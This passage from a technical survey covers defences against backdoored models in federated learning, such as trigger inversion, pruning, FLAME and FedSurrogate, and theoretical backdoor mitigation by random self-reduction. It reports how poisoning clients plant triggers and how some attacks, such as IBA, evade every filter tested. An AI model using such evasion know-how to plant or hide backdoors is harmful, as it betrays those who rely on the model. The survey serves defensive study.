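The server can also have honest clients train against the backdoor. FLIP, which Lian and colleagues describe as trigger inversion and hardening, runs the search from *Neural Cleanse* on the clients. Each honest client adds the pattern it finds to its own images, keeps their correct labels and trains on them. If the pattern resembles the attacker's trigger, the honest updates counteract the backdoor instead of leaving it to fade. The clients don't have to reveal anything new, so the method is compatible with secure aggregation. However, it requires extra computation on the clients, and it probably shares trigger inversion's difficulty with triggers that are large or warp the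 image.

Lockdown, a defence from 2023, limits which weights a client can change rather than how much it can change them. Each client trains only a subset of the weights, and this subset changes over time to suit the client's data. Attackers and honest clients tend to end up with different subsets because their tasks differ. The server then removes the weights that appear in too few clients' subsets. Like the median, this puts honest minorities at risk, because the server can mistake weights that only a few honest clients need for weights that only attackers need.

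### Pruning and unlearning after training

If the backdoor is already in the shared model, the server can try to remove it. Fine-pruning needs clean data to find inactive units, but a server in federated learning often has little or none. Wu and colleagues therefore have the clients measure the activity:

1. Each client runs its own images through the final model and ranks the neurons in the last convolutional layer by average activity.
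2. The server averages the rankings.
3. It removes neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy on a small validation set falls below a limit. If the server has no such set, the clients report the accuracy on their own data.

A malicious client can submit a false ranking, but the effect is limited. With ten clients and 100 neurons, one client can move a neuron's average rank by at most 9.9 places. If clients reported raw activity instead, a malicious client could submit any number. In a second version, each client votes on which neurons to remove.

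Pruning completely removed a backdoor that made the network read a 9 as a 1, but it failed when the target was a 5, because the network used the same neurons for the backdoor and for ordinary digits. Wu and colleagues therefore also limit extreme weights. Suppose nine neurons each add 1 to the correct label's score, and two neurons that respond to the trigger add to the score of the attacker's label. Those two must add more than 4.5 each for the attacker's label to score higher. If the server caps every contribution at 2, they add at most 4 in total, and the network chooses the correct label.

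On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, pruning and capping together reduced the average attack success rate from 99.7% to 1.9%, but also lowered accuracy by 5.5%. When the clients also fine-tuned the pruned model, accuracy fell by only 1.7%, but the attack success rate was 6.4%. This again suggests that the network used some of the same neurons for classification and the backdoor.

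Lian and colleagues tried three repairs on CIFAR-10 models, using 100 clean images on the server. Fine-pruning and ordinary fine-tuning left the backdoors in place. Unlearning, in which the server reconstructs a trigger with *Neural Cleanse* and trains the model to ignore it, lowered the backdoors' success rate to between 12% and 58%, but also lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 percentage points. It was least effective when the attackers had divided the trigger's four pieces, in the corners of the image, among themselves. That backdoor still worked 58.4% of the time after unlearning, compared with 35.4% when each attacker had trained on all four pieces. No single piece still activated a backdoor once the whole trigger had stopped working.

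Another kind of unlearning tries to undo the contribution of particular clients. FedRecover reconstructs the shared model from a stored history of updates. The server must know which clients were malicious and must have kept their individual updates. Secure aggregation prevents it from keeping those updates.

### Filters that look for attackers

FLAME filters out suspected attackers and limits the influence of the remaining clients. It groups updates by direction, keeps the largest group, clips the updates in it and adds noise to the result. The clipping and noise are meant to limit the effect of any malicious update that passes the filter. Three research groups tested FLAME on CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger and got very different results. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) used FLAME as a baseline for its own filter.

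| Test | Malicious clients | Malicious updates rejected | Attack success under FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dao and colleagues | 10 of 100, picked at random | 11.5% | 84.2% |
| Lian and colleagues | 4 of 100, picked at random | 78.2% | 27.7% |
| Abacha and colleagues | 4 of 20, in every round | 99.8% | 1.9% |

In the last two tests, the malicious clients trained for six and five passes per round, respectively, and the honest ones for two, which probably made the malicious updates easier to recognise. In the first test, about 96% of the updates FLAME rejected came from honest clients, and the attack succeeded more often than with no defence.

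In BackdoorIndicator, the server plants a harmless backdoor of its own in the shared model before sending it out, using images unlike any in the training data. Honest training tends to erase this backdoor, but training on another backdoor tends to preserve it, so the server rejects updates in which it survives. Dao and colleagues tested the method against five attacks, and in four of them it caught at least 93% of the malicious updates. But only 11% to 14% of the updates it rejected were malicious. In rounds that included an attacker, that share would have been about 15% if the server had rejected every update, so BackdoorIndicator appears to have rejected nearly all of them. It also caught only 67% of the malicious updates in the fifth and simplest attack, the fixed patch, which still succeeded 81.6% of the time.

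Multi-Krum did best as a filter. More than 80% of the updates it rejected were malicious, and it caught more than 80% of the malicious updates. The attack success rate was 12.2% for the patch but 35.4% for edge cases, although Dao and colleagues write that it was below 20% for both. They also gave the filter the number of malicious clients in each round, which a real server wouldn't know.

The IBA attack succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 against all six filters, even though BackdoorIndicator caught 99.3% of its updates. Optimised triggers like IBA's are partly adversarial examples, so they exploit weaknesses that honest training also leaves in the model. Rejecting updates cannot remove those weaknesses.

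In FLTrust, the server trains on a small clean dataset and compares the resulting update with each client's. It gives more weight to client updates that point in a similar direction and scales them all to the same length. With 100 clean images, Lian and colleagues found that FLTrust admitted 63.5% of the malicious updates on CIFAR-10 but kept the attack success rate to 20.6%. It hardly reduced clean accuracy, while FLAME reduced it by about five points more than FLTrust did. Multi-Krum had a lower attack success rate, 9.4%, but its accuracy was about two points below FLTrust's.

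### FedSurrogate and the cost of false alarms

Abacha and colleagues designed FedSurrogate to reject fewer honest clients. In each round, the server does the following:

1. For each layer $\ell$, it measures how much the clients disagree about the direction of change, as the average of $1-\cos(\Delta_i^{\ell},\Delta_j^{\ell})$ over all pairs of clients, where $\Delta_i^{\ell}$ is client $i$'s update to that layer.
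2. It takes the five layers with the most disagreement and groups the clients by their updates to those layers alone. The largest group becomes the trusted set and the rest are suspects.
3. It scores how well each client's model agrees with the overall direction of training, averages the score over past rounds, and uses it to move clients between the two sets.
4. For each remaining suspect, it replaces the five layers with those of the most similar trusted client and keeps the other layers. These repaired models count 0.3 in the average, compared with 1 for trusted clients and 0.7 for clients that step 3 cleared.

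(The paper describes a high score in step 3 as typical of honest clients, but its rule clears suspects with low scores, so one of the two is probably a mistake.)

Step 4 reduces the harm from a false alarm, because a wrongly flagged client still contributes most of its layers. False alarms were also less frequent. Abacha and colleagues tested their defense on four datasets against a patch, DBA's split trigger and Neurotoxin, which hides its changes in weights that honest clients seldom alter. Their defense wrongly flagged 1.1% to 9.1% of honest clients, and the attack success rate never exceeded 2.1%. FLAME, the nearest baseline of similar effectiveness, wrongly flagged 31% to 32%.

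FLAME's figure hardly varied between datasets, possibly because of the size of the experiment, which had 20 clients, four of them malicious. If FLAME's largest group has to contain more than half of the clients and usually contained the minimum of 11, it left out five of the 16 honest ones, or 31%. The gap between the two methods might differ with another number of clients or share of attackers.

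Abacha and colleagues claim that their method, FedSurrogate, has the lowest false-alarm rate for every combination of dataset and attack, but their results include exceptions. For example, both FedSurrogate and an older method called FoolsGold stopped the Neurotoxin attack on CIFAR-100, but FedSurrogate flagged 7.9% of honest clients and FoolsGold flagged 1.0%.

### Clients with different data and attackers who adapt

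Some filters perform very differently depending on how similar the clients' data are. Abacha and colleagues ran the same CIFAR-10 tests with even and uneven splits of the data across clients. The table shows averages over the three attacks. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other, on the assumption that attackers working together send similar ones. AlignIns compares the directions and signs of updates.

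| Defence | Attack success, even data | Attack success, uneven data | Accuracy lost, even data | Accuracy lost, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoolsGold | 0.5% | 25.9% | 1.1 points | 3.7 points |
| AlignIns | 0.3% | 60.7% | 1.2 points | 2.5 points |
| FLAME | 0.7% | 1.8% | 3.6 points | 6.8 points |
| FedSurrogate | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0.9 points | 2.4 points |

All four defences worked when data was divided evenly among clients, so we can learn little from such a test about how AlignIns performs when hospitals or phone users have different data. An uneven split didn't always weaken AlignIns, though. It also stopped all three attacks on unevenly divided CIFAR-100.

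In *FAROS*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to fixed settings. Their filter builds on an earlier one that exaggerates the largest entries in each update to make hidden backdoors stand out. If the exaggeration is too strong, honest clients with unusual data stand out too. In each round, FAROS therefore measures how much the clients' updates differ and exaggerates less when they differ more. It also compares every client's update with the centre of a group of similar updates, because a single reference client might be unusual.

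Another approach uses the differences between clients to recognise false alarms. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) studies decentralised learning, where there is no server and each participant exchanges models with a few neighbours. A participant that receives a model searches it for a trigger using its own data. This search produces many false alarms, since a neighbour with mostly pictures of cats will send a model that tends to predict "cat". The participant therefore asks the sender's other neighbours what they found. If the model has a real backdoor, they should find similar patterns in similar places, whereas false alarms give patterns that look random and differ from one neighbour to the next. The participant rejects the model only if enough neighbours found a matching pattern.

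This method reduced attack success rates from over 70% to below 7% and kept accuracy within five points of that achieved by a defence that knew who the attackers were. It assumes that all attackers share small, patch-like triggers and that every participant has enough honest neighbours. It also requires participants to see each other's individual models.

Some defences give each client a reputation based on its behaviour over time. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) combines this reputation with a search for directions in which a few updates are extreme outliers, and gives suspicious clients less weight. It reports attack success rates of about 1.1% to 11% on traffic signs, compared with 23% to 76% for two earlier defences. A reputation is easier to build for ten hospitals that take part in every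 round than for millions of phones, most of which the server rarely picks.

Few of these defences have been tested against attackers who know how they work. Abacha and colleagues tested FedSurrogate against two attacks they designed to defeat it and an existing attack that poisons only the layers most important to the backdoor. The attack success rate stayed below 2.6%. But on CIFAR-10, the existing attack lowered accuracy to 84.7% and raised the share of honest clients flagged to 16.4%, well above the 10% limit that Abacha and colleagues give for their main tests. They did not test triggers optimised against the shared model, though such triggers defeated every filter that Dao and colleagues compared.

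FedSurrogate also depends on honest clients forming the largest group. The attack success rate was below 1.6% with up to 35% of clients malicious, but it rose to 15.3% at 40% and 74.9% at 45%, even though honest clients were still in the majority.

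## Removing backdoors by querying the model at random points

The comparison between handwashing and removing a backdoor without detecting it comes from Or Zamir, who helped prove in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable. In Mathematical Sciences Institutes' *Finding vulnerabilities in machine learning*, he also compares this kind of removal to antibacterial gel, which people use without checking whether they need it. Goldwasser and colleagues turned this idea into algorithms with proofs in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, which they presented at the theory conference STOC in 2025.

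Their algorithms query the suspect model at random inputs and use its answers to work out the correct answer at the input of interest. Nobody would accept a model that was often wrong on ordinary inputs, so most of its answers at random inputs are right, wherever the attacker put the backdoor. Randomised smoothing lacks this protection because it queries only points near the input of interest.

### A calculator that is sometimes wrong

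Suppose a calculator adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo $N$, which means that it keeps only the remainder after division by $N$. It gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. If $x+y$ is one of the sums it gets wrong, asking again won't help. Instead, the user can pick a random number $u$ and compute

$$(x+u)+(y-u)$$

with three calls to the calculator, two for the brackets and one to add the results. Each call is wrong about 15% of the time, so the chance that at least one of them is wrong is at most about 45%. The final answer is therefore right at least 55% of the time. The user repeats this with a new $u$ each time and takes the majority answer. After 1,001 repetitions, the chance that the majority is wrong is less than 0.1%. The user never learns which sums the calculator gets wrong.

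This is a random self-reduction, a way to compute the answer at a chosen input from the answers at random inputs. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) traces the idea to Goldwasser and Micali, who used it in the 1980s to show that if the problem behind an encryption scheme is hard in the worst case, the scheme is also hard to break on average. In the early 1990s, other researchers used such reductions to turn a program that is right on most inputs into one that is very likely to be right on any given input.

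The calculator procedure works because the errors are random. An attacker could instead corrupt every sum that begins with $x$. With $N=1{,}000$ that is only one sum in 1,000, but it would spoil the call that computes $x+u$ in every repetition. To resist an attacker, each query must be equally likely to land anywhere, whatever the input of interest is. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) describes a method with this property. If a program $P$ is supposed to multiply by a fixed number modulo $N$, for example, the user picks a random $r$ and computes

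$$P(x+r)-P(r).$$

Both $x+r$ and $r$ are uniformly random, although each determines the other once $x$ is known. If $P$ is wrong on 15% of inputs, the result is right at least 70% of the time, even if an attacker chose where to put the errors.

### What counts as removing a backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues call an algorithm that removes backdoors without detecting them a mitigator. It can query the suspect model $f$ and draw clean labelled examples, but it doesn't need the model's weights. A global mitigator returns a new model, while a local one takes an input $x^*$ and returns a label for it.

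To define security, they compare the mitigator's output with a canonical model, which is a clean model defined independently of the suspect one. It could be, for instance, the model that the bank would get by training honestly on its own data. Since training uses random numbers, the definition refers to a distribution of canonical models. Let $D$ be the distribution of inputs and labels in the real world, and let $L_D$ be a model's average error on it. A mitigator is secure for a family of such distributions if, for every $D$ in the family, there is a canonical distribution $\mathcal G^*_D$ such that for every suspect model $f$ with $L_D(f)\le\varepsilon_0$,

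$$\Pr[L_D(g)\ge\varepsilon_1]\le\mu(s)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lambda(\mathcal G,\mathcal G^*_D)\le\mu(s).$$

Here $g$ is the mitigator's output, $\mathcal G$ is the distribution of $g$, and $\lambda$ measures the distance between two distributions. The bound $\mu(s)$ becomes negligible as the defender raises the security parameter $s$. The left condition requires the output to be accurate, and the right one requires it to be nearly canonical.

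The order of the conditions matters because $\mathcal G^*_D$ has to be fixed before anyone chooses $f$. Suppose Snoogle has two accurate classifiers, one honest and one backdoored, and can deliver either. After mitigation, both must be within $\mu(s)$ of the same canonical distribution. If $\lambda$ is the total variation distance, the two results are at most $2\mu(s)$ apart, so Snoogle's choice has practically no effect on the model the bank ends up using. Alam and Saalmann express the same idea with a simulator, an imaginary algorithm that never sees the suspect model but produces nearly the same output from clean data.

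This definition covers any backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues count any malicious choice among the accurate models as a backdoor. That includes choosing a classifier that always approves applications from a secret list of favoured customers, even without a trigger. The definition doesn't guarantee a correct answer for every customer, since the canonical model can make mistakes, as any honestly trained model can, but the attacker can't choose where they occur.

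A bank could satisfy both conditions by ignoring Snoogle's classifier and training its own, so mitigation is worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources than training a new classifier.

### What the defender can check and what it must assume

The defender can check that the suspect model is accurate. For instance, if a classifier makes no mistakes on 460 clean examples, the defender can be 99% confident that its error rate is below 1%. The defender doesn't need to know anything else about the model, so the proofs also cover backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

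The condition on $D$ is usually an assumption. Each mitigator requires the inputs to be spread uniformly over a known region and the labels to be close to a function with a particular mathematical structure. Tests for such structure exist in some cases, including one by Kong and Valiant for linear functions, but their test also needs assumptions. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that assumptions about $D$ are reasonable because the attacker chooses only the model, and the data occurs naturally. The examples treated as clean must also be clean. The guarantee does not hold if any of these conditions is false.

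Uniform inputs are a strong assumption for a bank. A loan application picked uniformly at random from all combinations of age, income and address would usually describe an implausible customer. Snoogle's classifier could be very accurate on real applications but wrong on most random ones, and the bank's accuracy test wouldn't reveal the errors. Photographs have the same problem, because an image with uniformly random pixels is noise.

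### Rebuilding a classifier from its Fourier coefficients

The global mitigator works on classifiers whose input is a list of $n$ bits, each written as 1 or −1, and whose answer is also 1 or −1. Any such function can be written as a weighted sum of parities. The parity $\chi_S(x)$ is the product of the bits in a set of positions $S$, so it is 1 if an even number of them are −1, and −1 otherwise. The sum is

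$$f(x)=\sum_S\hat f(S)\,\chi_S(x),\qquad \hat f(S)=\mathbb E_x[f(x)\,\chi_S(x)],$$

where $\mathbb E_x$ is the average over all inputs. The weight $\hat f(S)$ is called a Fourier coefficient and measures how closely $f$ agrees with that parity. For example, the majority of three bits is

$$\operatorname{maj}(x_1,x_2,x_3)=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2+\tfrac12x_3-\tfrac12x_1x_2x_3.$$

For the bits 1, 1 and −1, this gives $\tfrac12+\tfrac12-\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1$, as it should.

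Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the true labels are close to a $\tau$-heavy function, meaning one whose non-zero coefficients all have a size of at least $\tau$. For the majority of three bits, $\tau=\tfrac12$. Their algorithm is as follows:

1. Query the suspect model to find the sets $S$ with large coefficients. The list must include every set whose coefficient has a size of at least $2\tau/3$ and none whose coefficient is smaller than $\tau/2$.
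2. For each set on the list, estimate the coefficient again from $m$ clean examples, as the average of $\chi_S(x_i)\,y_i$.
3. Add up the parities with these new weights and return the sign of the sum as the new classifier.

With 1,000 bits there are $2^{1000}$ sets, so the defender can't check them all. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which does step 1, splits the sets into those that include the first position and those that don't. It estimates the sum of the squared coefficients in each group, discards any group whose sum is too small, splits the remaining groups by the second position, and repeats this for each later position. The squared coefficients of a classifier add up to 1, so only a few groups can remain at any stage. The estimates require the model's outputs at pairs of random inputs that share some of their bits. Access to the suspect model helps because a set of random examples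 would hardly ever contain such pairs.

Suppose Snoogle supplies a classifier that computes the majority of the first three bits of a 20-bit input. Its backdoor reverses the answer whenever the last ten bits match a secret pattern, which happens for one input in 1,024. Reversing an answer changes $f(x)\chi_S(x)$ by 2, so no coefficient can shift by more than $2/1{,}024$, or about 0.002. The four coefficients of size ½ stay close to that size and the others stay close to zero, so Step 1 finds the same four sets as it would in a clean model.

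The mitigator doesn't use Snoogle's classifier after that. The four new estimates can each be wrong by up to 0.25 without changing the sign of the sum. About 290 clean examples are enough to keep all four errors within that limit with 99.9% probability. The new classifier then gives the true majority on every input, including those with the trigger.

The general theorem requires the suspect model's error rate to be at most $(\tau/12)^2$, which is about 0.0017 for $\tau=\tfrac12$. Snoogle's classifier meets this condition, since its error rate is about 0.001. The bound comes from the fact that if both the suspect model and the true function disagree with the labels on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, then

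$$\sum_S\bigl(\hat f(S)-\hat h(S)\bigr)^2\le16\varepsilon,$$

where $h$ is the true function. No single coefficient can then differ by more than $4\sqrt\varepsilon$, which is at most $\tau/3$. A coefficient of at least $\tau$ in the true function is still at least $2\tau/3$ in the suspect model, and one of zero is at most $\tau/3$. The list of sets is therefore the same for every sufficiently accurate model, unless the Goldreich–Levin algorithm fails, which has negligible probability. A less accurate model could be missing one of the true coefficients entirely, and the attacker could choose which one.

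The bank could detect this backdoor by comparing the old and new classifiers on a few thousand random inputs, but this wouldn't reveal the signature backdoor, because the bank can't produce a valid signature.

For a majority of three bits, the bank could easily learn the function without Snoogle. Mitigation is more useful when the answer depends on, for example, ten unknown bits out of 1,000. There are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to choose the ten bits. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such functions from random examples when the number of relevant bits grows with $\log n$, but the mitigator still runs in polynomial time. However, with ten relevant bits the coefficients can be as small as 1/512, so the suspect model must be wrong on no more than about one input in 38 million. Checking that would take more than 100 million clean examples, and few models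 are that accurate even without a backdoor.

### Extending a random line to the input

The local mitigators handle models that output numbers, such as credit scores. In the simplest case, the true score is close to a linear function $h$ of $n$ numbers, and the inputs are drawn uniformly from a convex region, meaning one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

The method for multiplication modulo $N$ doesn't work directly when inputs lie between 0 and 1. If $r$ is a random point in that range, $x^*+r$ will often be greater than 1, and it doesn't wrap around as it would modulo $N$. Even the points that stay in the range aren't uniformly distributed, so an attacker could predict where the queries would be and corrupt the model there.

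Instead, Goldwasser and colleagues use two random points that lie on a line with $x^*$. Along any line, a linear function changes at a constant rate, so its values at two points determine its value everywhere else on the line. The procedure for one estimate is:

1. Pick a point $x$ uniformly from the region.
2. Draw the line from $x^*$ through $x$ to the edge of the region, and call its length $t$.
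3. Pick a second point $x'$ on this line at a random distance $r'$ from $x^*$, with probability density $n\,r'^{\,n-1}/t^n$.
4. Query the model at $x$ and $x'$ and extend the straight line through the two answers back to $x^*$.

Step 3 uses a non-uniform density because choosing $x'$ uniformly along the line, though simpler, would select points near $x^*$ too often. Suppose the region is a ball and $x^*$ is its centre. A uniform choice would put $x'$ in the inner half of the radius half of the time, but the ball with half the radius has only $2^{-n}$ of the volume, which is one part in 1,024 for $n=10$ and about one in $10^{30}$ for $n=100$. An attacker could spoil half of the estimates by corrupting the model throughout that small ball, without noticeably affecting its accuracy.

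The correlated sampling lemma states that, with the correct density, $x$ and $x'$ are both uniform over the region, whatever $x^*$ the attacker chooses. In 100 dimensions, half of the points are more than 99.3% of the way to the edge. The lemma's proof has to avoid the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, in which different ways of conditioning on an event of probability zero give different answers.

If $x$ is at distance $r$ from $x^*$, the estimate in step 4 is

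$$(1-\lambda)\,f(x)+\lambda\,f(x'),\qquad\lambda=\frac{r}{r-r'}.$$

Suppose the true function along the line is $h(t)=2+3t$, where $t is now the distance from $x^*$, and the two points are at $t=0.9$ and $t=1.0$. The correct answers there are 4.7 and 5.0. With $\lambda=-9$, the estimate is $10\times4.7-9\times5.0=2$, the correct value of $h(0)$. If the model instead gives 5.01 at $t=1.0$, the estimate falls to 1.91. The error grows from 0.01 to 0.09 because the two points are close together and far from $x^*$.

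In $n$ dimensions, both points tend to be near the edge and a distance of order $t/n$ apart, so errors grow by a factor of order $n$. To get a final error of at most $\delta$, the algorithm requires the suspect model to be within $\delta/20n$ of the true labels on at least 99% of inputs, and the labels to be equally close to a linear function.

The other 1% of answers can be completely wrong, so the algorithm repeats the procedure $320s$ times. It discards pairs of points that are too close together ($|\lambda|>4n$) and takes the median of the remaining estimates. On average, at least an eighth of the pairs remain. At least two thirds of their estimates are expected to be within $\delta$, so the median is very likely to be too. With $s=10$, the algorithm makes at most 6,400 queries, whatever the number of dimensions, and the chance of an error above $\delta$ is less than one in 5,000.

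The precision requirement is much harder to meet. If the suspect model takes 10,000 numbers as input and the bank wants scores accurate to 0.1, the model has to be accurate to 0.0000005.

The attacker can also still influence outputs within the permitted error. Suppose the bank approves applicants with scores above 0.5. With $\delta=0.1$, Snoogle could raise an applicant's score from 0.45 to 0.52 by slightly changing the model's answers according to their distance from that applicant's input. One remedy is to add a random offset to the score and round it down to a multiple of $\beta\delta$. The distribution of each output is then within about $1/\beta$ of the canonical one in total variation. But with $\beta=10$, the attacker can still change the probability of an outcome by up to about 10 percentage points, and the error can reach $11\delta$, or 1.1.

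### An unbiased version

Goldwasser and colleagues can prevent the attacker from shifting the average score if each true label equals a linear function of the input plus independent noise that is symmetric around zero and rarely large. In practice, this condition means that applicants' true scores may vary at random, but nobody can manipulate them.

This version takes $x$ from a clean example and uses the true label $y$ there instead of the model's answer. It still needs the model's answer at $x'$, where an error by the model would distort the estimate by

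$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr).$$

The defender can't compute this distortion because the true label $y'$ is unknown. However, $x$ and $x'$ have the same distribution, so the model's errors at clean examples are distributed like its errors at $x'$. The algorithm therefore measures the corresponding distortion at a clean example from a different line and subtracts it. Errors on the same line could be related in a way that biases the result. The resulting estimates are scattered symmetrically around the correct value, no matter how the attacker altered the model.

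Goldwasser and colleagues combine the estimates into one answer by splitting them into batches, taking the median of each batch and averaging the medians. A batch's median stays within the range of the good values as long as most of the batch is good, and the average of the medians is unbiased because the estimates are symmetric. Averaging all the estimates directly would let a few huge errors dominate. A common alternative, averaging each batch and taking the median of the averages, also fails if the attacker can corrupt a third of the estimates, because 98% of batches of ten would then contain at least one corrupted value.

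The expected score is then exactly $h(x^*)$ for every applicant. The attacker can still make individual scores vary more, so an applicant just below the threshold might occasionally be approved.

The paper also proves that with about $\sqrt n\ln n$ clean examples, errors grow from $\delta/n$ to at most $\delta/n^{1/10}$ when $n$ is large enough. The formula in the proof requires $n$ to exceed about $10^{51}$ for this bound to hold, so for any real model the main proven benefit is the lack of bias.

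### Polynomials

The same approach works when the true function is a polynomial, because a polynomial of degree $d$ in many variables becomes a polynomial of degree at most $d$ in one variable along any line. Its values at $d+1$ points on the line determine its value at every other point on the line.

Alam and Saalmann explain the exact version, in which all arithmetic is modulo a prime number. The defender picks a random direction $b$ and queries the model at $x^*+b$, $x^*+2b$ and so on up to $x^*+(d+1)b$. Each of these points is uniformly random. If the model is wrong on at most $1/(3(d+1))$ of inputs, all the answers are right at least two thirds of the time. For a quadratic, the answer at $x^*$ is

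$$3f(x^*+b)-3f(x^*+2b)+f(x^*+3b).$$

Suppose the function is $x^2$ modulo 101, and the defender wants its value at 5 and picks $b=10$. The model's answers at 15, 25 and 35 should be 23, 19 and 13. The formula gives $69-57+13=25$, which is $5^2$. In this setting, an answer is either exactly right or wrong, so there are no small errors for the formula to amplify.

With real numbers, evenly spaced points on a line wouldn't be uniform over the region, so the defender chooses them by correlated sampling. The algorithm fits a polynomial to the model's answers on each of $s$ random lines and takes the median of the fitted values at $x^*$. But errors now grow by a factor of $O(nd^2)^d$. The proof requires the suspect model to be within

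$$\delta_0=\frac{\delta_1}{4\,(80nd^2)^d}$$

of the true labels on all but $1/(20d)$ of inputs, where $\delta_1$ is the permitted final error. Even for a quadratic in ten variables, the model's answers must be about 41 million times as precise as the final answer. If the scores are around 1 and the permitted error is 0.1, that is more precision than the 32-bit numbers commonly used in neural networks provide. For a cubic in 100 variables, the factor is about $1.5\times10^{15}$.

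This is still a large improvement on an earlier method by Arora and colleagues, whose errors grow by a factor of $2^{n^{O(d)}}$. That method also assumes that the model is accurate at every input, which would rule out a backdoor. However, it works even when the defender doesn't know the input distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that growth of order $n^{\Omega(d)}$ is unavoidable in a closely related problem.

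### Queries compared with learning afresh

The table compares what each mitigator needs with what is needed to learn the function from random examples. The figures for clean examples exclude the examples the defender uses to check the suspect model's accuracy.

| True labels close to | Required accuracy of the suspect model | Queries | Clean examples | Learning afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau$-heavy function | wrong on at most $(\tau/12)^2$ of inputs | polynomial in $n$, $1/\tau$ and $s$, for the whole model | at least of the order of $s/\tau^2$ | about $n^{\log n}$ steps with a known method for degree $\log n$ |
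| Linear function | within $\delta/20n$ on 99% of inputs | at most $640s$ per input | none | of the order of $n$ examples |
| Linear function with harmless noise | within $\delta/n$ on 90% of inputs | $2s$ per input | $s$ | of the order of $n$ examples |
| Polynomial of degree $d$ | within $\delta_1/4(80nd^2)^d$ on all but $1/(20d)$ of inputs | $s(d+1)$ per input | none | at least $n^{\Omega(d)}$ examples |

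A cubic polynomial in 100 variables has 176,851 coefficients, so learning it from scratch would generally take at least that many examples. But the mitigator can answer for one input with about 5,500 queries to the model, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure.

However, the local mitigators must repeat their queries for every new input. If a bank used the basic linear version with $s=10$ on 100,000 applications, it could need up to 640 million queries. The local approach is therefore most useful when clean labels are expensive and queries take little compute, or when only a few decisions are important enough to protect.

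### Finding tasks with suitable structure

All these results are theoretical, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe them as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models. They leave open whether more common kinds of data have a structure that would allow random self-reductions. They also suggest that a defender who knows the network's architecture or weights might do better than one who can only query it.

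Software might help find suitable structure. *Learning Randomized Reductions* presents Bitween, a tool that runs a program on random inputs, uses regression to look for equations relating its outputs, and then tries to verify them formally. But Bitween looks for relations between a program's outputs, and a mitigator needs relations that hold for the true labels. For many tasks, nobody has a formula for those labels. For language models, Alam and Saalmann raise the similar question of whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way.

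## What removal cannot guarantee, and proving honest training instead

Querying a suspect model at random points can take fewer resources than training a new one, but the proofs all assume that the true labels have a particular structure. Without that structure, the model's answers may be no more useful to the defender than ordinary labelled examples.

### Why queries do not help with every kind of data

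Feldman (2009), in *On The Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning*, proved that if a learner has to work for every distribution of inputs, it gains no real advantage over learning from random labelled examples alone by also being able to ask for the label of any input. The result applies to learners that assume nothing about the labels and look for a classifier almost as accurate as the best one in some class.

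The proof turns any method $A$ that makes queries into one that doesn't:

1. Draw a large sample of labelled examples.
2. Run $A$ as if nothing existed outside the sample. When $A$ needs a random example, pick one from the sample. When $A$ queries an input in the sample, look up its label. When $A$ queries any other input, make up an answer.
3. Return the classifier that $A$ produces.

The made-up answers do no harm because they are for inputs outside the sample, so they can't affect any classifier's error on the sample. $A$ works for every distribution, including one that draws only from the sample, so its classifier is close to the best possible on the sample. If the sample is large enough, every classifier in the class has about the same error on it as on real data, so $A$'s classifier is close to the best possible on real data too.

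The necessary sample size depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Consider rules that approve a loan if the applicant's income exceeds some threshold. They can label one income either way, but no threshold approves the lower of two incomes and refuses the higher, so the VC dimension is 1. For VC dimension $d$, permitted error $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, the sample size is of the order of

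$$\frac{d\ln(d/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Learning without queries takes roughly this many examples anyway, so the simulation adds little cost.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to backdoor removal by considering a suspect model that has no backdoor and is right on every input. A defender who queries it gets the correct answer for any input they choose, but even that is no better than learning from random examples. The result doesn't cover a defender who also reads the model's weights.

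They also give an argument that applies when labels have no structure. Suppose a coin flip decides the label of each of the 1,048,576 possible 20-bit inputs. A defender who uses 1,000 clean examples and queries the model 99,000 times learns at most 100,000 labels and has to guess the rest. Someone without the model would need about 105,000 random examples on average to learn 100,000 labels, so having the model barely reduces the total number of examples and queries needed.

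However, both classifiers would be right only about 55% of the time, so nobody would want either. If a classifier does well on inputs it has never seen, the labels must have some structure, though not necessarily the kind that a mitigator needs.

### How much queries can help with parity functions

Feldman's simulation does not apply to the proven mitigators, because they guarantee success only when inputs are spread evenly over a known region. A sample of a million 1,000-bit inputs covers almost none of the $2^{1000}$ possibilities. Nearly all of a mitigator's queries would fall outside the sample, and made-up answers to those queries would corrupt its output.

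Parity functions show how large the advantage of queries can be. Suppose the label of a 1,000-bit input depends on whether the number of 1s in a secret set of positions is odd or even, and 10% of labels are wrong. To test whether the first position belongs to the set, the defender queries a random input, flips its first bit and queries again. If both answers are right, they differ if and only if the position is in the set. Each input is uniformly random, so the chance that either answer is wrong is at most 20%. The majority result from 101 such pairs is almost certainly right, and testing every position takes about 200,000 queries.

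With only random examples, the fastest method that Feldman cites takes about $2^{n/\log n}$ steps for $n$ bits, or roughly $10^{30}$ steps for 1,000 bits, ignoring constants. The problem is hard because some labels are wrong. If they were all correct, linear algebra would find the set from little more than 1,000 examples. Cryptographers widely assume that no efficient method exists for the noisy problem. Feldman also proves that, if one-way functions exist, queries help with some class of functions on uniform inputs. The existence of one-way functions may be a weaker assumption than the hardness of the noisy problem.

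### A game in which the defender sees the input

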